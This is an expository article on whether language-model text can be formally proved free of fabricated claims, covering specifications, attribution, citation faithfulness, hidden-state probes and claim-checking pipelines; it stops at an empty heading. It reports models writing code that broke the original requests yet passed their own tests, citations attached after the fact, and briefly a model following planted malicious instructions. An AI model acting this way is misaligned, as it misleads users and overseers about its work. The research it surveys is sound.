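# Whether generated language-model text can be formally verified to contain no fabricated claims

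## What a proof about a text would have to prove

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system, such as a program or a piece of hardware, meets a precisely stated requirement. The proof covers every possible input, not only the sample that a test would run. A large language model is a program that writes text in response to a prompt, and the text sometimes contains claims that have no basis, such as a citation to an article that doesn't exist. A proof that a text contains no such claims would be valuable in medicine, law or finance. But someone must first state "no fabricated claims" precisely enough to prove, and there are several ways to do that.

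### How a language model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual design, the decoder-only transformer, converts each token into a list of numbers. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then computes how similar the current token is to each earlier one and takes an average that gives more similar tokens more weight. Working models stack many such layers. The last layer yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next.

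No step in the generation loop looks up a fact. After "the number of patients was", a number is likely, and the model will produce one even if its training text never contained the right figure. Many products now run a search first and put the results into the prompt, which changes the probabilities but not the loop. A model can also learn to write "I don't know", but this too is a likely continuation, not the result of a failed search.

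The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the set of all true factual statements from the part of that set contained in the training data. Factual errors then have two sources: the training data omits some true statements, and the model learns and retrieves the rest imperfectly.

A proof about one generated text need not cover another text generated from the same prompt, because the model samples its output at random. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) calculates how often two runs on the same prompt differ. If μ(y) is the probability of output y, two independent draws differ with probability 1 − Σ μ(y)². This is about 87.5% for a distribution with about three bits of Rényi-2 entropy, which he considers typical for a next token at the standard sampling setting.

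### Specifications, proofs and the trusted base

A specification is the exact statement that a formal proof establishes. For a program that starts and stops, *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) describes a common form of specification, which assumes some relation among the program's variables at the beginning and asserts a relation among them at the end. A specification for a program that sorts a list might require only that the output be in ascending order, but a program that always returns an empty list would meet it. A better specification also requires the output to contain the same items as the input. Both specifications can be proved rigorously, but only a proof of the second shows that the program sorts the list.

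Verification does not protect against a poor specification. Amster and Baker (2026) start from this problem in *claimcheck*. A proof shows that a program satisfies its specification, but not that the specification captures what its author meant. Expert review does not fully solve the problem, because experts also overlook subtle errors of meaning in specifications, according to *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026). The same paper identifies the effort of writing specifications as the main obstacle to formal verification in practice.

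*FCP* (Shashank, 2026) distinguishes conformance from fidelity. Conformance is whether a product satisfies a formal reading of a requirement, and standard proof engines decide it. Fidelity is whether that reading means what the prose means. No procedure decides fidelity, but a single case can refute it. If two people independently formalize the same requirement and their versions disagree about a case, at least one version is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence. Shashank had three language models write code for ten tasks with conflicts planted in the instructions. The code violated the original requests 33 times, and every violation passed the models' own tests. Shashank's protocol, which compares two isolated formal readings before certifying, still certified three of the 33. In those three cases, both readings and all three models had resolved the same ambiguous phrase in the same way.

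The specification is therefore part of the trusted base, which is everything a proof depends on but does not check. McCarthy lists other parts for an ordinary program. The machine may fail, the manual may describe the machine incorrectly, the compiler may be wrong, and the program that checks the proof may have a fault. He was not very worried about the proof checker. It is a single program, so it is worth having people examine it very closely, and its bugs are unlikely to be exactly the kind that would make it accept a false proof of its own correctness.

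Modern proof checkers can also accept unfinished proofs. Lean 4 is a language for writing proofs, with a small core program, the kernel, that checks every step. It also has a placeholder keyword, "sorry", that stands in for any proof the user has not yet written. Koomullil's earlier paper, *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), points out that a proof generator could use "sorry" in place of every required proof and the kernel would accept the result. Koomullil therefore also requires an audit of the axioms behind each proof.

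For language-model output, the audit reveals kinds of assumptions that McCarthy did not need. Koomullil sorts them into four tiers: the three standard axioms of Lean, ordinary theorems that nobody has yet formalized in a suitable form, cryptographic assumptions, and the judgments of learned models or human experts about language. Further work can remove the second and third tiers, but the fourth remains because removing it would require a formal account of what makes a natural-language sentence correct.

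A checker, which may be a program or a model, decides whether a claim passes. It is sound if every claim it passes meets the specification. Soundness doesn't limit what the checker rejects, so a checker that rejects everything is sound. If the specification is "the records state this", a checker that passes only sentences found verbatim in the records is also sound, but it rejects every correct paraphrase. More useful checkers also reject some acceptable cases, because some questions can't be answered with the time or methods available. Shashank's protocol marks a requirement as unknown when its engines reach no conclusion, and never counts that as a proof. A sound checker for prose would also have to abstain when it can't reach a conclusion, by dropping the claim or giving no answer, and how often it abstains would largely determine whether anyone uses it.

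### The target as a formula

Write T for the text, C(T) for the list of claims in it, and P for the property that each claim must have. The target is then:

**for every claim c in C(T), P(c)**

An invented example will serve throughout. The records of a clinic show that it enrolled 102 patients in 2023 and 120 in 2024. Its table of serious reactions has no row for 2024. A language model writes a short report on the clinic, with these five claims:

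1. The clinic enrolled 120 patients in 2024.
2. This was 18 more than in 2023.
3. None of them had a serious reaction.
4. The director called it the clinic's best year.
5. A new referral rule caused the rise.

Each of the five raises a different difficulty.

The list of claims depends on the function C, which splits the text into statements that a reader can judge separately. The model's report might have packed all five claims into a single sentence. If C returns four and loses the one about the referral rule, a proof about those four is still valid, and if C returns none, the formula is true of any text. Koomullil uses a second call to a language model to do the splitting, and he guards against lost claims with a test. When the claims are joined together again and put into a standard form, they must equal the original answer in the same form. A program can check that equality. That the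 rebuilt answer preserves the original's meaning is a separate assumption, which he places in his fourth tier.

Shashank's method for prose has a similar dependence. It divides a response into sentences or lines and labels each one, for example as "states a feature". The proof engines work only on the labels, and their verdict is exact relative to those labels. An early run showed how much the labels can differ from real prose. The engines constructed an email that satisfied all the formal rules by putting its sales points inside the closing line. No real email does this, and Shashank had to add a rule against it.

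The second choice is the property P, which could be truth, support from a named body of evidence, or derivation from some source. A claim can have one of these without the others. P can be defined precisely and still be a poor choice. Li and colleagues work with whole answers and count one as a hallucination if it falls outside F(q), the set of acceptable answers to a query q. They concede that this definition depends on the form of the words, so a correct answer in unexpected wording falls outside F(q). It also requires a list of acceptable answers for every query, which nobody has outside narrow subjects.

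A third choice, which the formula does not show, is whether T stands for one text, every text a system might produce, or every text in answer to every possible prompt. A proof about one text can be made only after that text is generated, and it covers no other text. Li and colleagues state the widest version, in which the condition holds for all queries q. Agarwal and colleagues write it as "for all w in D, R(M(w)) = 1", where M is the model, D the set of inputs and R the required property. They explain that testing cannot establish this because the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. A sound verifier that can only run the model and check its output must, in the worst case, try every one.

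That bound applies to a verifier that treats the model as a black box and D as a bare list of strings. Agarwal and colleagues try to avoid it by replacing the model with a weighted automaton, a simpler mathematical object that existing methods can analyse. Their construction covers a single-layer transformer, and the automaton only approximates it.

Covering all prompts takes less work if the proof doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Shashank takes this approach for software agents in which a language model proposes actions and ordinary code decides which ones to carry out. The proof treats the model's proposal as a free variable, which may take any value. A rule proved this way holds for every output of the model, including one that follows malicious instructions planted in a document. Shashank calls such a rule "enforced", and calls a rule "delegated" if it holds only when the model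 behaves well, so that the user has to trust the model.

The same arrangement is possible for text. If a checker between the model and the reader lets through only the claims that pass, a proof about the checker covers every prompt, however bad the model is. The guarantee then depends on C and P. An agent's proposed action reaches the code in a fixed format, which makes the action easy to identify, but a sentence about a clinic has no such format.

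### Semantic and computational verification

Koomullil distinguishes semantic verification from computational verification. Semantic verification would establish that an output is correct about the world, as in "this diagnosis is correct". It would require a formalization of the world, which he does not attempt. Computational verification establishes that an output meets a stated specification, given the inputs. In his patent paper, he compares this to a formally verified calculator, which guarantees the arithmetic while the user remains responsible for the numbers entered.

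If the clinic's records are wrong about the 120 patients, a text can match them perfectly and misinform its reader, and the proof will still succeed. Koomullil acknowledges that his own system cannot catch a fabrication that the model repeats in every answer and that a corrupted document collection happens to support. He claims only that the system makes the dependence on inputs visible, so that an auditor can examine each assumption and reject it.

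Programmers had this argument long before language models. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) the philosopher James Fetzer argued that the phrase "program verification" trades on an equivocation. Algorithms are logical structures, and one can prove things about them. A program running on a machine is a causal system, and nobody can know the behavior of a causal system by deduction alone, since chips overheat and wires break. He concluded that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee how a program performs. His target was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written that the consequences of executing a program follow by pure deduction from its text. (Hoare's sentence includes the words "in any given environment", which some of those quoting it left out.)

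The article caused an uproar. *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989), a letter from ten researchers, called Fetzer's version of the field a straw man because practitioners did not claim absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer replied that Hoare had claimed such guarantees. In *Fetzer*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) argued that verification compares a program with a specification, so any program can be verified in one step against a specification that is trivially true. This refutes the claim that verification is impossible, but it does little to answer Fetzer's actual worry, because meeting a trivially true specification guarantees nothing about how a program will perform.

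The logician Jon Barwise gave the better reply in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He granted that a proof concerns a mathematical model and that no proof can show that the model fits the machine. But the same is true of all applied mathematics, which engineers rely on every day with good reason. How useful a proof is depends on how well the model fits. Barwise thought the fit was better than average for computers, because people build them and understand how they work. He was much less confident about modeling a computer's surroundings, above all its users, and he noted that many supposed program errors are really failures to foresee a situation.

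McCarthy's draft reply to Fetzer distinguishes two kinds of specification, using the example of a program that directs aircraft to land. The first kind relates the program's inputs to its outputs, for instance that it clears a plane to land only after the previous one has reported leaving the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. The second kind requires that the planes land safely, which depends on the sensors, the radio and the pilots' obedience. Proving this requires a theory of all these things, and the proof is only as good as the theory.

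Koomullil's distinction is close to McCarthy's, with a text in place of the landing program. The requirement that the clinic report agree with the enrollment table is a specification of the first kind, and a proof that the report meets it can be as firm as any proof about software. The requirement that the report be right about the clinic is of the second kind, and a proof of that has to use the table as its theory of the world. Barwise's grounds for confidence do not automatically apply to the table. Engineers know how a processor works because they designed it, but the accuracy of an enrollment table depends on how the clinic fills it in.

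## False, unsupported and fabricated claims

The property P could rule out any of three faults:

- A claim is **false** if it does not match the world.
- A claim is **unsupported** if it does not follow from a named body of evidence, whether or not it is true.
- A claim is **fabricated** if the system produced it without deriving it from any source or valid inference, whether or not it is true.

The body of evidence is usually a record store, meaning a fixed set of documents, tables or databases. The cases in the table all use the sentence "The clinic enrolled 120 patients in 2024", but they differ in the true number, what the clinic's records contain, and how the model produced the sentence.

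| True number | Clinic's records | Where the model got "120" | False | Unsupported | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | copied from the records | no | no | no |
| 120 | 120 | guessed | no | no | yes |
| 118 | 120 | copied from the records | yes | no | no |
| 118 | 120 | guessed | yes | no | yes |
| 120 | no entry | copied from a newsletter | no | yes | no |
| 120 | no entry | guessed | no | yes | yes |
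| 118 | no entry | copied from a newsletter | yes | yes | no |
| 118 | no entry | guessed | yes | yes | yes |

All eight combinations of false, unsupported and fabricated can occur, so none of the faults implies another. A lucky guess is fabricated even though it is true and may agree with the records. A claim copied accurately from a wrong record is false but not fabricated. A true figure from a newsletter outside the record store is unsupported even though its source is good.

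Whether a claim is fabricated also depends on what counts as a source. A document in the prompt clearly counts. Training text should too, since a model that recalls a figure it learned from a news article has not invented it, even if nobody can find the article. Li and colleagues define a related fault, "procedural hallucination", in which every statement in an answer is true but no item in the training data supports any of them. Their formula compares the answer with the training data and does not take into account how the model produced it. If the training data contains the figure but the model failed to learn it and guessed correctly, the answer is not classed as a hallucination. If the model copied the figure from a document in the prompt that was not in its training data, the answer is classed as one.

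### How the field's terms fit

Researchers have used "hallucination" for all three faults. The older technical usage comes from summarization, where the evidence is a single document. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the document. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document. For example, one system described Sadiq Khan as a former mayor of London when the article presented him only as a likely candidate. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the document does not contain. Both are unsupported claims, and either can be true. Another system correctly dated the mayoral election to 2016, although the article did not give the year. Maynez and colleagues call this a "factual hallucination" and accept such additions if they improve the summary.

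In their study, annotators examined single-sentence summaries that systems had generated for 500 BBC articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of them. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false, so for those systems, lack of support was a good sign of falsehood. It would be a less reliable sign for summaries written by BBC journalists, which often include true background that the article leaves out.

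*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changes what the text has to agree with. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the training data. The paper reserves "factuality" for agreement with the world. In one example, someone asks a model about the latest Summer Olympics in December 2024. The model's training data ends in September 2023, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is false, because Paris had hosted the 2024 Games, but it is not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. In another example, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where the document says they took place. The model answers Paris, which is true of the world but is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

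This extrinsic hallucination is closer to fabrication, but it is hard to test for because outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues write questions from Wikipedia, which they assume is in the training data. They also ask about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse, so any description a model gives must be invented. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that popular question sets such as TriviaQA do not clearly measure hallucination in this sense, because usually no one has established that the model's training data contains the answers.

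"Faithfulness" also has several meanings. In summarization, it means agreement with the source document. Li and colleagues use "faithfulness hallucination" for an answer that fails to follow the user's instructions. Researchers who study citations call a citation "faithful" if the model actually used the cited document.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a more careful standard for support, "attributable to identified sources". The system must supply a set of passages along with its sentence. The sentence must be understandable in its context, and it must be possible to rewrite it so that it stands alone. In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, for example, "he was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A generic hearer must then be willing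 to affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to these passages" followed by the rewritten sentence. A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date is enough, because the hearer can subtract. By the same reasoning, "18 more than in 2023" is attributable to the clinic's enrollment table.

A sentence can meet the standard even if the passages are false. Whether it meets the standard also depends on what the hearer knows. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of adding up the running times of three films to get the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, which works only for someone who knows that those films make up the trilogy. They had five annotators judge each output. A formal proof would have to replace the hearer's judgment with an exact relation between passages and sentences. The system must also supply passages, but the definition doesn't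 require it to have used them to write the sentence.

### Why the text alone cannot settle it

That gap matters for any attempt to prove that a text contains no fabricated claims:

1. Whether a claim is fabricated depends on how the system produced it.
2. Two runs of a system can produce the same string, one by copying a record and the other by guessing.
3. A test whose only input is the string gives both runs the same verdict.
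4. The verdict is therefore wrong for one of them: the test either passes a fabricated claim or rejects a properly derived one.

The first premise follows from the definition, and the third is true of any function of the string. (A test that uses random numbers can vary its answer, but its chance of passing is the same for both runs.) The second premise is empirical, and there is good evidence for it. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have learned where she was born, or it may have guessed from her Swedish-sounding name. They also inspected 1,209 correct completions by the model GPT-2 XL, which earlier researchers had used to study how models recall facts, and judged that 510 probably relied on such shortcuts.

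A checker could stay sound by rejecting both runs, but it would then have to reject every string that a model might produce by guessing. A language model assigns some probability to almost any string, so the checker would reject almost everything.

Giving the test access to the record store does not help, because the records are the same in both runs and the test still receives identical inputs. It can establish that the records support the claim, but not where the claim came from. Only evidence about the run itself, such as a log of lookups or a recording of the model's internal values, could distinguish the two runs.

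### Is support enough?

A reader of the clinic's report may not care whether the model looked up the figure of 120. If the records also give 120, the reader has the right figure either way. I think this objection succeeds for a single claim that a reliable checker has compared with the records, apart from one difficulty about conflicting evidence. It is weaker when the checker makes mistakes or has not examined every claim.

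Suppose a checker wrongly passes 5% of unsupported claims. If a model copies nearly everything, perhaps 10 of its 1,000 claims are unsupported, and on average fewer than one gets past the checker. If the model guesses freely, 400 might be unsupported, and 20 get past. The second text is far less reliable, even though the checker is equally good in both cases. Unchecked claims are even less reliable, because a lucky guess about enrollment gives no reason to trust the next number. Li and colleagues similarly say that a model whose correct answers are coincidental remains unpredictable.

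Conflicting evidence is a problem even with a perfect checker. Suppose one document gives the enrollment as 120 and another gives 118. If a system starts with either figure and then looks for a document that agrees, it will find one. The claim will pass a test of support, but the reader won't learn that the documents disagree. A system that started from the documents would at least have both figures available.

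Requiring support also removes some true claims. For example, the director may really have called 2024 the clinic's best year in an interview that was in the model's prompt but not in the records. A strict checker would still drop the sentence.

### Citations attached after the fact

A citation seems to be evidence of where a claim came from, because readers assume that the writer consulted the source. That assumption is false for systems designed to write an answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards. Other systems put retrieved documents into the prompt and have the model write the answer and citations together. It is an open question whether the model actually used the documents it cites in those cases.

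*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful if the document was also among those the model retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement. For example, a model can state that Berlin is the capital of Germany from what it learned in training, then cite a document that happens to agree. That citation is correct but unfaithful, and the output looks the same as if the model had used the document. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

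The researchers tested whether Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations, was matching words to documents instead of using their content. The model answered real user queries, with five retrieved Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers took short phrases that the model had supported with a citation, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". They added each phrase to the end of a different document, where it had no factual context, and ran the query again. If the model now cited the altered document for the same phrase, they took this as a sign of word matching.

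When the altered document was random, the model cited it in 116 of 936 cases, or 12%. The rate was 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but had not cited, and 55% for documents that it had cited for some other statement. Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalization is common, but they overstate the result in their abstract, where they say it affects up to 57% of citations. The 57% is the rate at which planted phrases attracted citations, and the share of ordinary citations that a model attaches after the fact could be much lower or higher. The researchers also tested only one model and assumed that adding a phrase does not change how the model arrives at its answer, which they acknowledge they did not verify.

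*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) repeats the planting test with a control the original lacked, and extends the question to models trained to run their own searches. The developers of three such models, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, reported answer quality but not how many citations were faithful.

The causal condition is also hard to test when a document contains a fact the model already learned in training, because removing the document would leave the answer unchanged even if the model had used it. Wallat and colleagues allow for this by requiring that a change to the document alter either the statement or the process that produced it, but detecting a change in the process requires looking inside the model.

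### Recall and invention inside the model

Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can record all of its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is correct. They may also change the numbers and see how the output changes. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses the second technique on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find the components that affect whether the model adds a citation, and treats the result as a first step toward telling faithful citations from unfaithful ones.

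Models show clear signs of processing familiar and unfamiliar subjects differently. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identifies patterns in the hidden states that indicate whether the model recognizes a person or film. By artificially strengthening these patterns, the researchers could make a model refuse questions about subjects it knew, or invent details about subjects when it would otherwise have refused to answer. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, showed eight models questions with several candidate answers and used their hidden states to work out which answer each model recognized as correct. Balanced accuracy was between 0.70 and 0.87, where chance is 0.25. This method can reveal that a model knows an answer, but not that it used this knowledge when it wrote a particular sentence.

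Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, examined what such signals measure. They had two models complete 12,293 factual prompts, then divided the wrong answers into two groups by how much the model's predictions changed when they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name. A large change meant the model had relied on something it associated with the subject. For example, "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" draws on a real and frequent association between the two names. A small change meant the answer had little to do with the subject, as when a model names a birthplace for a person it has learned nothing about.

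Cheang and colleagues then trained probes to separate each group of wrong answers from correct answers, and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For LLaMA-3-8B, the best probe scored 0.93 on wrong answers unconnected to the subject but only 0.69 on wrong answers based on an association. Wrong answers based on an association made up 14% of all answers about well-known subjects, but only 1% for the most obscure ones. The researchers conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true.

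A signal of recall is not enough to detect fabrication, though it might seem better for this purpose than a signal of truth. In the Obama example, unless some source says that he was born in Chicago, the model has inferred his birthplace from how often the two names occur together. That inference is invalid and the claim is fabricated, but inside the model it looks much like a recalled fact.

Higher scores exist, but they depend on the test conditions. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, report an AUROC of 0.952 for a simple probe, but limit their conclusions to the controlled pairs of examples they used. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), both the new method and a standard probe performed poorly when trained on two sets of questions and tested on a third. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) notes that a hidden state contains information about the question,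 such as its subject area, that any model could pick up. A probe could therefore learn which questions tend to be hard without learning anything about the memory of the model being tested.

All of this evidence is statistical. A proof would need a theorem that whenever the model's internal values meet some condition, the model derived its claim from a source. The operator can record the whole computation, but there is no definition of "derived from a source" in terms of those values. Researchers therefore estimate the connection from labeled examples, and the labels are themselves approximate. Cheang and colleagues had to choose a threshold for a "large" change. Saynova and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to estimate which facts a model had memorized. Their classifier distinguished recall, shortcuts, guesswork and ordinary text with 72% to 78% accuracy, depending on the model. This is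 well above the 25% expected by chance, but the classifier still got more than a fifth of cases wrong.

### Indifference to truth

Some philosophers think that every claim a model makes has a suspect origin. In his essay *On Bullshit* (1986), Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, from the bullshitter, who does not care whether what he says is true. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this distinction to language models in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They objected to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. In their view, a model is always producing plausible text, whether or not the text is true. They consider its output bullshit at least in a "soft" sense, which requires no intention to deceive.

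This account explains why a correct answer does not prove that the process behind it was sound. But indifference to truth does not imply fabrication, since a clerk who does not care whether the enrollment table is right can still copy it accurately. The account also applies equally to every claim, so it cannot help anyone distinguish the reaction rate that a model made up from the figure that it copied. It is also debatable whether models are wholly indifferent to truth. After initial training on large amounts of text, developers commonly train a model further on the ratings of human reviewers, and Li and colleagues list factual accuracy among the things that reviewers rate. This further training rewards what reviewers believe to be accurate, which is related to truth but not the same as it.

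### True claims that mislead

A text can avoid all three faults and still mislead its reader. Suppose the clinic's records also show that 30 of the patients enrolled in 2024 came from a neighboring clinic that had closed. A report that gives only the total of 120 and the increase of 18 is accurate, and a model could have copied or calculated both numbers from the table. A reader would probably conclude that the clinic was attracting more patients on its own, but without the transfers its enrollment would have fallen to 90.

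The formula "for every claim c in C(T), P(c)" cannot detect this, because it checks only the claims in the text, one at a time. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to mark an output as not fully attributable if it was misleadingly worded or lacked important context. This rule goes beyond their formal definition, which the statement about the clinic meets, since any hearer would affirm that, according to the records, the clinic enrolled 120 patients. The annotators could apply the rule because they judged each output as a whole and could use common sense to decide what was important.

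A formal version would need a second condition, that the text reports every record relevant to it. A program can check this if someone specifies the relevant records in advance, for example with a rule that any comparison of enrollment between years must mention transfers. Without such a rule, relevance depends on what the reader wants to know. Checking claims individually can make the problem worse. If the model's draft mentioned the 30 transfers in a sentence that the checker could not confirm, the checker would drop that sentence and pass the two that mislead.

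## Checking claims against retrieved evidence

The usual way to check a generated text is to split it into claims, search a store of records for passages about each claim, and ask a language model whether the passages support it. The property P is then that the retrieved passages support the claim, and the model takes the place of the hearer in Rashkin and colleagues' definition of attribution.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave the procedure its standard form. They had three systems write biographies of 183 people. Annotators, helped by a language model, split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information. Other annotators then checked each fact against Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, and a system's score is the average over its biographies, excluding refusals. InstructGPT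 scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searched the web before answering, 71.5%. The definition assumes that whether the source supports a fact is never debatable, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, keeps all three assumptions.

SAFE, a method from 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes SAFE's search step, in which a model writes five queries for each claim, refining them as it goes, and collects the top three results for each query.

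Researchers designed FActScore to rate models, which is easier than checking that a particular text has no fabricated claims. The best automated versions came within two percentage points of the human scores, but these scores are averages, in which errors on individual facts can cancel out. Labeling each fact by coin toss would have given InstructGPT a score of about 50%, only 7.5 points from the human figure, while mislabeling about half of the facts. A reader who relies on one claim therefore can't infer from a close average that the claim was labeled correctly.

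### Splitting the text into claims

If the splitter misses a claim, no later step will check it. Metropolitansky and Larson compared four splitting methods, including their own, Claimify, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. They used GPT-4o for all four.

| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details captured | Claims whose verdict changes when context is added |
|---|---|---|---|
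| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 11.5% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 13.0% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 12.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 11.9% |

VeriScore rarely distorts the text but leaves 44% of the checkable details unchecked. DnD captures the most details, but more than one in ten of its claims do not follow from the answer. Claimify skips a sentence if its meaning remains ambiguous in context. Unless the program also deletes that sentence, the reader receives an unchecked sentence in a text that appears to have passed. GPT-4o also graded the results, and the researchers reviewed small samples by hand. They disagreed with five of the 80 verdicts they reviewed on whether a claim followed from the text.

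Other manual checks have been more favorable. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers reviewed 410 extracted claims and found only one that misstated the original answer, although 13 more were unclear out of context. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers about veterinary medicine, had problems in 11 of 120 segments. Five of these were slight changes of meaning, and none was an omission.

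It is also unclear how finely to split text into claims. "California and New York banned plastic bags" contains two claims, one about each state, but one could also extract "California exists". *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature for when splitting a claim preserves its truth. The splitter is therefore part of the trusted base, meaning that its correctness is assumed and not proved.

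Splitting text into separate claims can easily lose presuppositions. "A new referral rule caused the rise" presupposes that the clinic introduced such a rule. If the splitter lists only the causal claim, the judge has to notice that the rule itself needs support. Splitting can also hide a fault in how claims fit together. In a case from *VADE* (2026), a model listed five conditions for substituting one drug product for another, "only if all of the following are satisfied", but omitted a sixth, that the products match in dosage form, route of administration and strength. Each of the five would pass if checked separately. The introductory phrase is also literally true, because "only if" does not imply that the list is complete, but most readers would assume it was.

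### Making each claim stand alone

The clinic report's third claim, "None of them had a serious reaction", is useless as a search query until someone replaces "them". The natural rewrite is "None of the patients the clinic enrolled in 2024 had a serious reaction". A careless rewrite, "No patient at the clinic had a serious reaction in 2024", also covers patients enrolled in earlier years and leaves out reactions in 2025.

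Missing context can cause a judge to reject a correct claim or accept an unsupported one. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulation. If the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations", a search might return evidence that he opposes regulation in health care, and the judge would reject a correct sentence. In their other example, a sentence calls a man named Miller the architect of an immigration policy. If the extracted claim is "Miller has been described as an architect", the judge could accept it because of an article about a John Miller who designs buildings.

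To measure the effect, they wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence for both versions, and compared the verdicts. When they searched with Google, between 11.5% and 13.0% of verdicts differed between the two versions. In another 8% to 10% of cases, both versions passed, but the passages found for the short version did not support the full one. Some of the changes may be noise from the search or the judge, since they searched for each version separately.

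### Finding the passages

Search engines return passages that resemble a claim, but those passages may not show whether the claim is true. A search for the clinic's 2024 enrollment might return a long discussion of the 2023 figure and miss the table row that gives the 2024 figure.

*Facts&Evidence* (2025) presents a tool that checks text against the web, using GPT-3.5 as the judge. Its developers examined 30 wrong verdicts and traced 16 to problems with the evidence, eight to badly formed claims, and six to the judge. The evidence problems included searches that missed the right document and websites that blocked the program trying to read them. Changing only the search method raised the tool's F1 score on ChatGPT's text from 0.46 to 0.84. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors that the tool flags, and a perfect score is 1. With a newer judge, the share of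 wrong verdicts from each source could be different.

Evidence can also be out of date, which *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) identifies as a problem for time-sensitive claims. A judge that reads only five passages will miss a sixth that contradicts them. These failures can occur even when the record store is correct and complete. False, missing or planted records are a separate problem.

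### Judging support

A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is true. Either a small model trained to recognize entailment or a general language model given written instructions can check for this.

The hardest cases are often claims that are almost correct. *VADE* describes a model that summarized a financial filing by EOG Resources. The model reconstructed the figures correctly but wrote that an adjustment "was finalized". The filing had recorded the adjustment but still described the purchase price allocation as preliminary. A judge has to notice that one wrong word in an otherwise accurate summary.

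Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested 13 judges on claims from 14 public benchmarks and reported macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. Among judges given instructions but no worked examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 86.0 out of 100. Adding nine worked examples helped nearly every general model, and OpenAI's o1 then came first. MiniCheck, a small specialized judge, scored 81.2 and did noticeably worse on claims that require several steps of reasoning, of which the clinic report's "18 more than in 2023" is a simple example.

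Newer models' judgments still differ from people's fairly often. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three judges with two human annotators, who each labeled a separate set of about 100 claims. Gemini 3 Flash matched the annotators' labels on 90% and 95% of claims, GPT-5.2 on 82% and 94%, and Grok 4.1 Fast on 80% and 90%. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the labels from the best judge of summaries, Qwen3-32B, differed from a human's on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark.

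Cost can lead researchers to use a less accurate judge. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 agreed best with human labels, but it was too expensive to run on the full dataset, so the researchers chose Kimi K3.

### Where the human labels come from

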